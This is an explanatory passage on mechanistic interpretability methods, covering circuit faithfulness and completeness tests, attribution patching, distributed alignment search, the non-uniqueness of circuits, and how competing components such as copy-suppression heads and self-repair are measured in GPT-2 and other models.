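*Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of that difference.

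*Completeness* asks whether they still perform alike after the same damage. For any set of heads K in the circuit, removing K from both should leave a small gap:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model has two duplicate mechanisms, either of which is enough for the task, and the circuit includes only one. The circuit is faithful, but if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works. Wang and colleagues could not test every set of components. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads produced small gaps between the circuit and the model, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore far from complete by this test.

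*Minimality* means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head matter. With those other heads removed, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This threshold excludes irrelevant heads, but it is low.

Faithfulness is weak evidence for a circuit. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three fuzzier heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, even though the researchers knew that some of the omitted heads had a strong effect. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a circuit can produce about the right total when it omits some components that help and all those that oppose them.

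The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model identifies the subject by its repetition, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the subject a higher logit than the other name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead.

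The study examined only attention heads and left the MLPs intact. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads do not fully explain how the model does it.

### Faster searches

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component or connection tested. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric changes with each activation:

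estimated effect = (new activation − original activation) · gradient of the metric

The gradient-based estimate is accurate if the metric changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose instead that the metric is ReLU(*a*), and patching changes *a* from 2 to −4. The gradient at 2 is 1, so the estimated change is −6, but the metric only falls from 2 to 0, a change of −2.

Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging the gradient at several points along the way. At the five points 1.4, 0.2, −1, −2.2 and −3.4, the gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others. The average is 0.4, so the estimate is 0.4 × −6 = −2.4, much closer to the true −2. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used five steps when they compared this method with others. They tested one version that changes the model's inputs in steps and a slower one that changes the activations in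 steps.

Automated circuit discovery also selects which edges to keep. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes ACDC, a 2023 algorithm that repeatedly removes the edges with the smallest effect under activation patching. Its results are sensitive to the metric and to the effect size below which it removes an edge. Other methods learn a mask over the edges, much like the weight masks used to look for modules.

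The resulting circuit is a list of edges, but many studies test it while keeping every outgoing connection of its components. In the models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, this raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A list of edges should therefore be tested with only those edges intact. Even if it passes, other circuits may do equally well.

### Attribution graphs

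In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to trace circuits made of features instead of heads. The *attribution graph* for a prompt has a node for each active feature, input token and likely output. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" together activate a feature for a discussion about basketball.

If researchers freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. When one feature affects another directly through the residual stream, its contribution is its strength multiplied by the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the other reads. For example, if a "Michael Jordan" feature has a strength of 2.0 and the dot product is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. Researchers keep the most important nodes and edges as a graph, then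 test the graph by changing features in the original model.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out how the model computed them. For the indirect-object task, this would be a serious omission, because the graph could show that information moved from "Mary" to the last word, but not that the S-inhibition heads had directed attention away from "John". Attribution graphs also leave part of the MLPs' output unexplained. The corrections at each layer appear as error nodes, and the graph doesn't show what produced them.

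An attribution graph also contains only features that were active on the prompt. It can show opposed features that are both active, but if one feature completely suppressed another, the graph omits the suppressed feature and the edge representing the suppression.

### How the search methods compare

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare circuit-finding methods on the same tasks. These are the indirect-object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. They used four language models with up to 8 billion weights. They score a circuit C of a network N by a formula similar to the recovery formula:

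f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with everything ablated, so *f* is 1 when the circuit and the network have the same logit difference. Because *f* depends on how many edges the circuit keeps, Mueller and colleagues average over many circuit sizes. They report two scores: the average of *f*, which is higher for circuits that do the task better, and the average distance between *f* and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave more like the network. The second is better for studying competition, because leaving out components that oppose the right answer can raise the first. The table shows the second score.

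| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Same, with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Same, with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
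| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Integrated gradients on the inputs did best overall across both scores. Surprisingly, exact patching sometimes did much worse than attribution patching, which approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples because it is slow. Exact patching also tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together, but attribution patching has the same weakness.

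The values used to replace ablated activations mattered as much as the method. For GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, attribution patching scored 0.03 (lower is better) when the replacements came from contrasting inputs and 0.29 when they were mean activations. The comparison is biased towards contrasting inputs, because Mueller and colleagues also used them to test the finished circuits.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, which had no clear winner. Combining several methods' estimates gave the best task performance in several cases. Another entry matched the network's behaviour especially well. Among other changes, it discarded edges that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. However, it did worse than simpler methods on multiple choice with Llama-3.1 (0.45, against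 0.14 for integrated gradients on the inputs, where lower is better). Discarding such edges could also hide real competition, because two components may oppose each other on some sentences and agree on others.

### Testing for a variable in a proposed algorithm

A circuit shows which components matter, but a researcher may also have a hypothesis about what they compute. For example, they might suspect that a model adds two-digit numbers by the school method, with a carry variable that is 1 when the units digits sum to ten or more and 0 otherwise. *Distributed alignment search* looks for a subspace of the activations that plays the role of this variable.

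Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and 30 + 47, where it is 0. If we run the school method on 17 + 25 but take the carry from 30 + 47, the answer changes from 42 to 32. The researcher makes the corresponding change in the network, replacing only the part of the activation vector that lies in the chosen subspace:

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here h_base comes from 17 + 25, h_source from 30 + 47, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. For example, if h_base is (3, 1), h_source is (1, 5) and the subspace is the direction (1, 1), then h_new is (4, 2). The sum of the two entries changes from 4 to 6, as in h_source, while their difference stays at 2, as in h_base. If the network now answers 32, that is evidence the subspace carries the variable.

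Training adjusts the subspace to make the network's answers match the algorithm's on many such pairs. Researchers then count how often they match on new pairs. These are results for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers:

| What the researcher replaces | Carry in addition | Position of the right answer in multiple choice | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 35% | 46% | 53% |
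| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 38% | 58% | 64% |
| Selected entries of the vector | 47% | 66% | 68% |
| Subspace from distributed alignment search | 54% | 77% | 75% |

Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it learns its directions from the hypothesis, while the other methods can only select from existing directions. The autoencoder features were no better than the vector's own entries. Mueller and colleagues found only faint signs of a carry variable in Llama-3.1 and chance-level results in Gemma-2. The models may add by a different method, or they may represent the carry in a way that no linear subspace captures. Even a high score can mislead if patching the subspace produces the right answer by a route the model doesn't normally use.

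In the 2025 competition, one team allowed nonlinear transformations during training. On Llama-3.1, its simpler version raised the score for a city's continent from 75% to 84%, but the score for the carry stayed about the same, at 53%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough transformation can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have.

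## Checking whether the circuit found is the only one

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well even though a different circuit would do just as well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, similarly call an explanation of a network identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria. If several incompatible explanations meet them, a researcher who finds one can't call it *the* circuit or assume that the components it leaves out don't matter.

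### Two equal signals

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two signals, *a* and *b*, and both equal 5 on the input under study.

| Signals removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| *a* | 5 |
| *b* | 5 |
| Both | 0 |

Each signal is a minimal sufficient circuit, because it produces the right output on its own and needs all of its parts to do so. The two circuits share no parts. Ablating them one at a time would reveal neither, because the remaining one would still produce the right output. Neither signal changes when the other is removed, so this is not self-repair.

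A search that removes components one by one, as ACDC does, keeps whichever of the signals *a* and *b* it tests last. If it tests *a* first, removing *a* doesn't hurt performance, so the search removes it and then has to keep *b*. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare this to overdetermination, in which each of several causes would have been enough to produce the effect.

Another input may distinguish signal *a* from signal *b*. For example, when *a* is 5 and *b* is 3, *a* alone still gives the right output, but *b* alone does not. If the signals are equal on every input, no input can distinguish them, and the correct description of the network includes both.

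### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with the neurons that feed into it. They found 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

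They also started with an algorithm and looked for its variables in the activations. A network of this depth could compute XOR from AND, OR and NOT in 56 ways. They tested only two of these algorithms and found 159 ways to locate their variables in the activations that passed the interchange test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

There are so many explanations because XOR has only four possible inputs, so apart from noise, each neuron takes at most four values. Suppose a neuron's value is 0.1 for the input (0, 0), 0.4 for (0, 1), 0.5 for (1, 0) and 0.9 for (1, 1). With a cut-off of 0.2 the neuron computes OR, and with a cut-off of 0.7 it computes AND. Later neurons rule out some combinations of readings, but they can also be read in more than one way, so the possibilities multiply. This argument would fail if there were an independent reason to choose one cut-off. When Méloux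 and colleagues trained a network of the same size to compute several gates in parallel, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, until there were four.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. This would rule out *a* alone as an explanation of the two-signal network, since *b* matters as soon as *a* is gone.

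### Maps that can find any algorithm

A distributed alignment search that isn't limited to linear subspaces can find almost any variable, such as the carry in two-digit addition. If we run the school method on 17 + 25 but use the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, it gives 32. Suppose the layer under study has a different activation vector for every addition problem. An unrestricted map can then act as a table that labels each vector with a carry and everything else the algorithm needs. No real problem matches the combination "17 + 25 without a carry", so the map can assign it to any unused vector that makes the later layers answer 32, such as one very close to the vector for 10 + 22. If we fill in the rest of the table this way, a network that adds correctly passes the test perfectly, whether or not it computes a carry. The same construction works for any other algorithm that gives the same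 answers.

The argument assumes that the layer keeps different inputs distinct, that the later layers can produce every required answer from some vector, and that the map can be as complicated as necessary. Researchers usually block the argument by allowing only linear maps, but this assumes that the network represents its variables linearly. Testing on new pairs of problems rules out a map that has memorised the old ones, but not one that has learned to compute the carry itself from the two numbers. Fitting the same kind of map to a variable that the network doesn't need for its task would show how much of the score comes from the map.

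### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits for the same task. They learned a mask over the edges of GPT-2 Small, so that the selected edges could do the task with all others set to zero and the remaining edges could not. They then repeated the search with an added penalty for reusing edges:

penalty = (λ / number of edges) Σ pₑ

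The sum runs over the edges of the earlier circuits, and *pₑ* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the mask becomes more likely to keep edge *e*.

Two circuits found for the indirect-object task had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of about 32,500. Both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap (intersection over union) of 96/2,351, or 4.1%. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other benchmarks, mostly of grammar, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

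The overlap depends heavily on what researchers compare and what they ask of a circuit. These are further results for the indirect-object task:

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Edges, with the penalty | 4.1% |
| Edges, with different random seeds and no penalty | 18.5% |
| Heads and MLPs, with the penalty | 64.2% |
| Edges, another method trained only to choose the right name (least similar pair) | 6.4% |
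| Edges, same method trained to match all of the model's predictions (least similar pair) | 34.0% |

The overlap in the third row is weak evidence that the two circuits use the same components with different wiring, because each circuit includes about 70% of all components and chance alone would give an overlap of about 54%. The last two rows are more informative. As with the XOR networks, requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the original behaviour leaves less room for different circuits.

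The two circuits are not independent copies like *a* and *b*. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit's edges from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the few shared edges are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing.

Repeating a search can show which edges the resulting circuits share. Chen and colleagues ran the penalised search 20 times and found 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 that appeared in all of them. These 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name over 90% of the time, and 20 random sets of edges of the same size as the circuits would almost certainly have no edge in common. Chen and colleagues nonetheless describe the shared part as negligible.

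Three of the 11 edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They connect the input to the first MLP, that MLP to the value input of attention head 7 in layer 10, and that head to the output. The head is one of the two negative name movers from the indirect-object study, which lower the logits of names they attend to. The circuit may work because setting all other edges to zero makes the head's queries and keys the same at every position, so it should attend equally to every word. When "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head would then lower the logit of "John" more, leaving "Mary", the right answer, ahead. If this is right, zero ablation has made a head that normally opposes the right answer appear to produce it.

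Chen and colleagues argue that no single one of the three edges is essential. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling, because removing one edge already breaks the chain. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with over 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they found good ones when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

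### Why there should be many circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose that each component adds a fixed amount to every output that researchers check. GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLPs, and so 2^156, or about 10^47, possible circuits. If researchers check one logit difference on each of 20 sentences and can tell apart 100 values of each, there are 100^20 = 10^40 distinguishable results. Many circuits must therefore give the same result. (The paper counts only circuits of a fixed size, and adds a condition under which two of them must also have little overlap.)

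With 24 sentences, there are 10^48 possible results, more than there are circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees that two circuits agree. Counting all 32,500 edges would extend the guarantee to about 4,900 sentences, but it's less plausible that so many edges contribute independently. The argument also needs the separate assumption that the two circuits agree with the full model, since they could both give the same wrong answers.

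### Different edges for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether a model is really doing anything different when a search finds different circuits in it. They used a copying task in which a model reads six words, ten others, and then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a control mixture, but the copying rule was always the same. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits.

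In the largest model, two circuits for the same word-frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, compared with 36.6% for two circuits for different bands. The gap was small in every model (1.3 to 3.2 percentage points) but statistically reliable. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in the four biggest models. A researcher who compared only the edges might have concluded that the models handle rare and common words differently.

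The functional tests didn't support this. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges unique to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, compared with 1.0 point for the same number of random edges. The unique edges therefore helped with copying in general. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions also performed nearly as well as a full circuit, except in the smallest model, which was already bad at the task.

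Activations were also exchanged between prompts in the full models. In the four larger models, the answer followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same whether the source came from the same band or another one.

To check that their tests could have detected a difference, the same researchers trained ten small transformers to either copy a token from earlier in the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of them, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for these two rules overlapped by only 21.1%, compared with 78.9% for repeated searches on the same rule, and edges found in only one rule's circuit didn't help with the other rule. So the tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least in networks trained to have them. They could still have missed an advantage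 of less than about one to three percentage points, or two bands that use the same edges at different positions in the text.

### Whether the two papers conflict

The title of Chen and colleagues' paper suggests many mechanisms, while the title of Bayat Makou and colleagues' paper suggests only one. The papers share an author, Jingcheng Niu, and their data are compatible, but they define "mechanism" differently. Chen and colleagues use the word for a set of edges, so different edges count as different mechanisms. For Bayat Makou and colleagues, a mechanism is a computation that different edges can carry out.

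On the second meaning, different sets of components can implement the same mechanism. Suppose two heads both make the name movers avoid "John", and either is enough on its own. One circuit may include the first head and another the second, but both follow the same steps. Circuits can also use different mechanisms. If the three-edge circuit works by counting names, its method differs from the one the indirect-object study found in the full model.

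Low overlap alone doesn't show that two circuits compute the answer differently, or that the model contains several complete pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider such pathways possible but unproven, and say researchers would have to ablate several circuits together to find out.

### Patching an idle pathway

An invented example shows how patching a subspace can give the right answer by an abnormal route. Suppose three neurons determine the choice between "are" and "is". Neurons 1 and 3 both have the value 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but nothing reads neuron 1. Neuron 2 is always 0 on normal text, although later layers do read it:

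output = neuron 3 + 2 × neuron 2

A positive output means "are". A researcher now patches the direction (1, 1, 0) from a plural sentence into a singular one.

| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Plural | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Singular, direction (1, 1, 0) patched | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Singular, neurons 1 and 2 both patched | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

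The patch changes the answer to "are" by turning a difference in neuron 1, which has no effect, into activity in neuron 2, which is normally idle. This makes it look as if the direction carried the number of the subject. Patching neuron 3 alone would have worked equally well, so a search for the best direction would not favor the real pathway. Patching the larger subspace that contains the direction reveals the problem, because that patch has no effect (last row).

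Méloux and colleagues briefly describe the dispute over such cases. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent a network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, arguing among other things that explanations from distributed alignment search still allow researchers to predict and manipulate the model. Méloux and colleagues think that being clear about an explanation's purpose resolves the dispute. The direction (1, 1, 0) is good for someone who only wants to change the verb. But Wu and colleagues' reply doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which components normally decide the verb, because this direction includes a neuron that plays no part in the decision.

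### Checks for a proposed circuit

The first check is to test the circuit on new inputs, preferably ones for which rival explanations make different predictions. Researchers comparing two circuits should run each on the inputs used to find the other.

Researchers should also repeat the test with several types of ablation. In the copying study, when the replacement values came from other inputs, edges unique to one band helped that band 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others. With zero ablation the difference was at most 1.2 points, and with mean ablation it wasn't statistically significant. However, zero ablation left circuits in the larger models almost unable to do the task, which left little room for a difference to appear. Researchers should therefore report how well the circuit works under each type of ablation.

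A single search is not enough to show that a circuit is the only one. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches on the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion or more weights, and keeping the edges that most of the searches find. The searches should differ in more than their random seed. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer, and the resulting circuits shared 174 of 608 edges. Penalizing overlap between circuits shows how different good circuits can be.

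A circuit can be compared with random circuits of the same size. Each of the 75 copying circuits did better than 100 random sets of edges. This test is easy to pass because the random edges didn't have to connect the input to the output. Requiring that connection would make the test harder.

Finally, researchers should write down their predictions before running a test, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with the criteria for detecting two separate rules. Researchers could test the counting explanation of the three-edge circuit this way. If it is right, the circuit should do little better than chance when an extra sentence mentions "Mary" again, because both names then occur twice. In the indirect-object study, the full model still preferred the correct name in most such sentences.

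## Measuring which of two opposed components wins

A circuit can contain components that push the output in opposite directions. In the indirect-object circuit, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary" and the negative name movers lower it. The model still answers "Mary", so the name movers win, but we can't tell from the answer alone how much they win by, or whether one side affects the other.

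### A test for competition

Two components compete on an input if they favour different outputs and changing either one shifts the result. They favour different outputs when their direct contributions to the logit difference have opposite signs. To test whether each one affects the result, researchers weaken it and check that the model moves towards the answer the other favours, as it should if the two compete. Researchers also need an independent reason to treat the two as separate parts.

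Suppose a model reads "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". One component recalls facts from training and adds 3.0 to the logit of "Apple". Another copies from earlier text and adds 4.2 to the logit of "Google". If nothing else matters and these are the only two answers, the probability of "Apple" is

1 / (1 + e^(4.2 − 3.0)) = 23%

| Change | Logit of "Apple" minus "Google" | Probability of "Apple" |
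|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 23% |
| Copying halved | 0.9 | 71% |
| Memory halved | −2.7 | 6% |

Each change shifts the result in the expected direction, so the two components compete. Copying wins on this input, but it would lose if its contribution fell by more than 29%. That margin is worth reporting along with the winner, because a model that always outputs the most likely word would produce "Google" whether copying led by 1.2 or by 12.

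The measurement has four steps:

1. Choose inputs on which the two components should favour different answers, and check that the model can produce each answer when there is no conflict.
2. Read each component's direct contribution to both logits.
3. Strengthen and weaken each component by several amounts, and count how often each answer wins and how often neither does.
4. Repeat the interventions while holding the other component's output fixed.

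### Addition, suppression and switching

The fourth step is needed because opposed components can be related in different ways. Their scores may add up, one may suppress the other so that it contributes less than it would alone, or the context may switch on only one of them. The table, again with invented numbers, shows what happens in each case when a researcher ablates the copying component.

| Relation | Memory's contribution before | Memory's contribution after | "Apple" minus "Google" before | "Apple" minus "Google" after |
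|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.2 | 3.0 |
| Suppression by copying | 3.0 | 5.0 | −1.2 | 5.0 |
| Switching by context | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.2 | 0.0 |

If copying suppresses memory, ablating copying raises memory's contribution to 5.0. If the researcher ablates copying but holds memory's output at its original value, the logit difference reaches only 3.0. The other 2.0 is the part of copying's influence that comes from suppressing memory.

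With switching, memory contributes nothing on this input, and ablating it would change nothing. By the definition above, the two components don't compete here at all. Whatever reads the context has already settled the matter, so the researcher has to look for the component that does this, and change the context to see whether memory comes on. (Components may also compete for room in a shared representation, such as the J-space discussed in the next section, which calls for different tests.)

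### Facts against false statements

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied this conflict by giving GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B 10,000 prompts each, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 ranked the false answer above the true one on 96% of prompts, and Pythia did so on about 70%.

To see where this happened, they used the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream after any layer to logits as if that layer were the last. In GPT-2's early layers, the true answer's logit was highest at the subject ("iPhone"), and the false answer's was highest at "Google". At the last word, where the model makes its prediction, both logits grew from less than 1 to about 15. The false answer's logit began to exceed the true answer's after the fifth layer, and attention contributed more to this difference than the MLPs did.

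Applying the same conversion to each head's output showed which heads were responsible. Several heads in layers 7 to 10 strongly favoured the false answer. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 favoured the true one. Together, these two heads supplied about 70% of the network's total contribution against the false answer. They are also the two negative name movers from the indirect-object circuit.

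Heads on both sides attended mainly to the word "Google". The two opposing heads each lowered the logit of "Google" by about 1.1 and hardly raised the logit of "Apple".

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention that these two heads paid to the false answer, leaving every other attention value unchanged. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment with a wider range of multipliers:

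| Attention multiplied by | GPT-2 gives the true answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 4.1% |
| 2 | 13.8% |
| 5 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 52.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

Boosting random heads in the same layers up to tenfold usually left the false answer ahead of the true one, so the effect is specific to these two heads. In the last row, the model gave neither answer most of the time. Testing only 0 and 100 would have missed the effect, because the model gave almost no true answers at either value. In Pythia, Ortu and colleagues raised the share of true answers from 30% to about 50% by changing three heads.

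### Copy suppression

These heads suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true, so they don't specifically favor memorized facts over the context. Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that copying gave the right answer. Heads that suppressed only false statements should not have reduced accuracy here. But when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by five, GPT-2 gave the right answer less than 90% of the time, and with a multiplier of ten, less than 70%.

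McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already explained how the layer-10 head does this. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier components predict "love", a word that has already occurred.
2. The head's query reflects this prediction, so the head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

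Both halves of the mechanism appear in the head's weights. For 95.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the model predicts a token, the head's strongest match is with that same token in the text. For 84.7%, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. Removing everything the head does except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary text.

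Over ordinary text, the head improves the model's predictions because earlier components often copy too readily. Its opposition in the indirect-object task, where it lowers the score of the right answer, therefore need not be a fault. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium, and a weaker form in the Pythia models. They don't know why training produces it, but they discuss whether it corrects early heads that copy naively or keeps the model from being overconfident.

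Weakening copying doesn't guarantee that the fact will win. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms*, turned the second sentence of each prompt into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" This removed the repeated wording that invites copying, and GPT-2's share of true answers rose from 5% to 50%, about as much as boosting the two heads had achieved. (The two sets of prompts differed somewhat.) They then boosted the heads as well:

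| GPT-2's answer to 4,329 questions | Heads unchanged | Heads boosted |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| False | 2,171 | 175 |
| Neither | 0 | 1,403 |

After boosting, the share of all prompts that got the true answer rose from 50% to 64%. The paper reports 94% because it leaves out prompts that got neither the true nor the false answer. The number of false answers fell by almost 2,000, but the number of true answers rose by only about 600.

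Even when GPT-2 gave the true answer, it was often copying a word from the subject rather than recalling a fact. Campregher and colleagues found that in 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject contains the answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts and on only 23% of the rest. The gap was much smaller for Pythia, so it probably relied more on recall.

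The choice of prompts had a second flaw. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that the model could already complete correctly. But Dotsinski and colleagues found that, without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was the true answer for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia. On the other prompts, a win for the false answer is weak evidence about competition, because the true answer might have lost anyway. After Dotsinski and colleagues corrected this, the main findings held up in both models, but less well in a newer one, Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, one head strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Turning off that head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

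### Self-repair

An ablation can also understate how much a component contributes. Suppose a head directly adds 3.0 to the logit of the right answer. When a researcher ablates it, the logit falls by only 1.2, because later components now contribute 1.8 more. The measured drop is less than half of what the head contributed in the normal run.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two measurements:

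self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Here the difference is −1.2 − (−3.0) = 1.8. The ablation uses resampled values, which usually leave the head with a direct effect close to zero.

Copy suppression is one cause of self-repair. When the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative name movers lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues ablated all three name movers and found that the change in the two negative heads made up 39% of the compensation. If the same share applied to the invented head, 0.7 of the 1.8 would come from weaker suppression by opposing components. The backup name movers compensate by raising the logit. They normally attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so after the ablation they attend to it more.

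The ablation has therefore changed both sides of the competition. Other components can also compensate for lost opposition. When researchers ablate the negative head in layer 10, the one in layer 11 often suppresses more. When this happens, ablating one opponent at a time will make each look weak.

Self-repair also occurs outside this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after a whole layer of attention heads was ablated, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families after ablating single heads. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcompensated, and the right answer's logit rose after the ablation. Adding a standard percentage to an ablation result therefore can't correct for self-repair.

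Part of the repair comes from a step that researchers often ignore. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

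where *S* and *S′* are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component did anything new. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. It multiplies both answers' scores by the same factor, so it can enlarge a lead but not reverse it.

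Both measurements are valid: the direct contribution shows how strongly a component pushes the output in the normal run, and ablation shows what the model would do without it. Researchers can also measure the direct contribution by ablating the head while freezing all later components, including the scaling factor. Reporting both figures shows whether a component that seems unimportant is weak or easy to replace.

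### Whether context and memory have their own heads

Jin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that some attention heads, called "memory heads", serve only memory, while others, called "context heads", serve only the context. If so, researchers could compare the two groups to predict which source would win. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested the idea with two kinds of conflict. In one, a single sentence gave a false capital for a country. In the other, a whole paragraph supported the false claim.

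They looked for the heads in Gemma-2B whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer in the single-sentence case, then removed the same heads in the other case. A positive number means removing the head made the context's answer more likely.

| Head | One false sentence | Supporting paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
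| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

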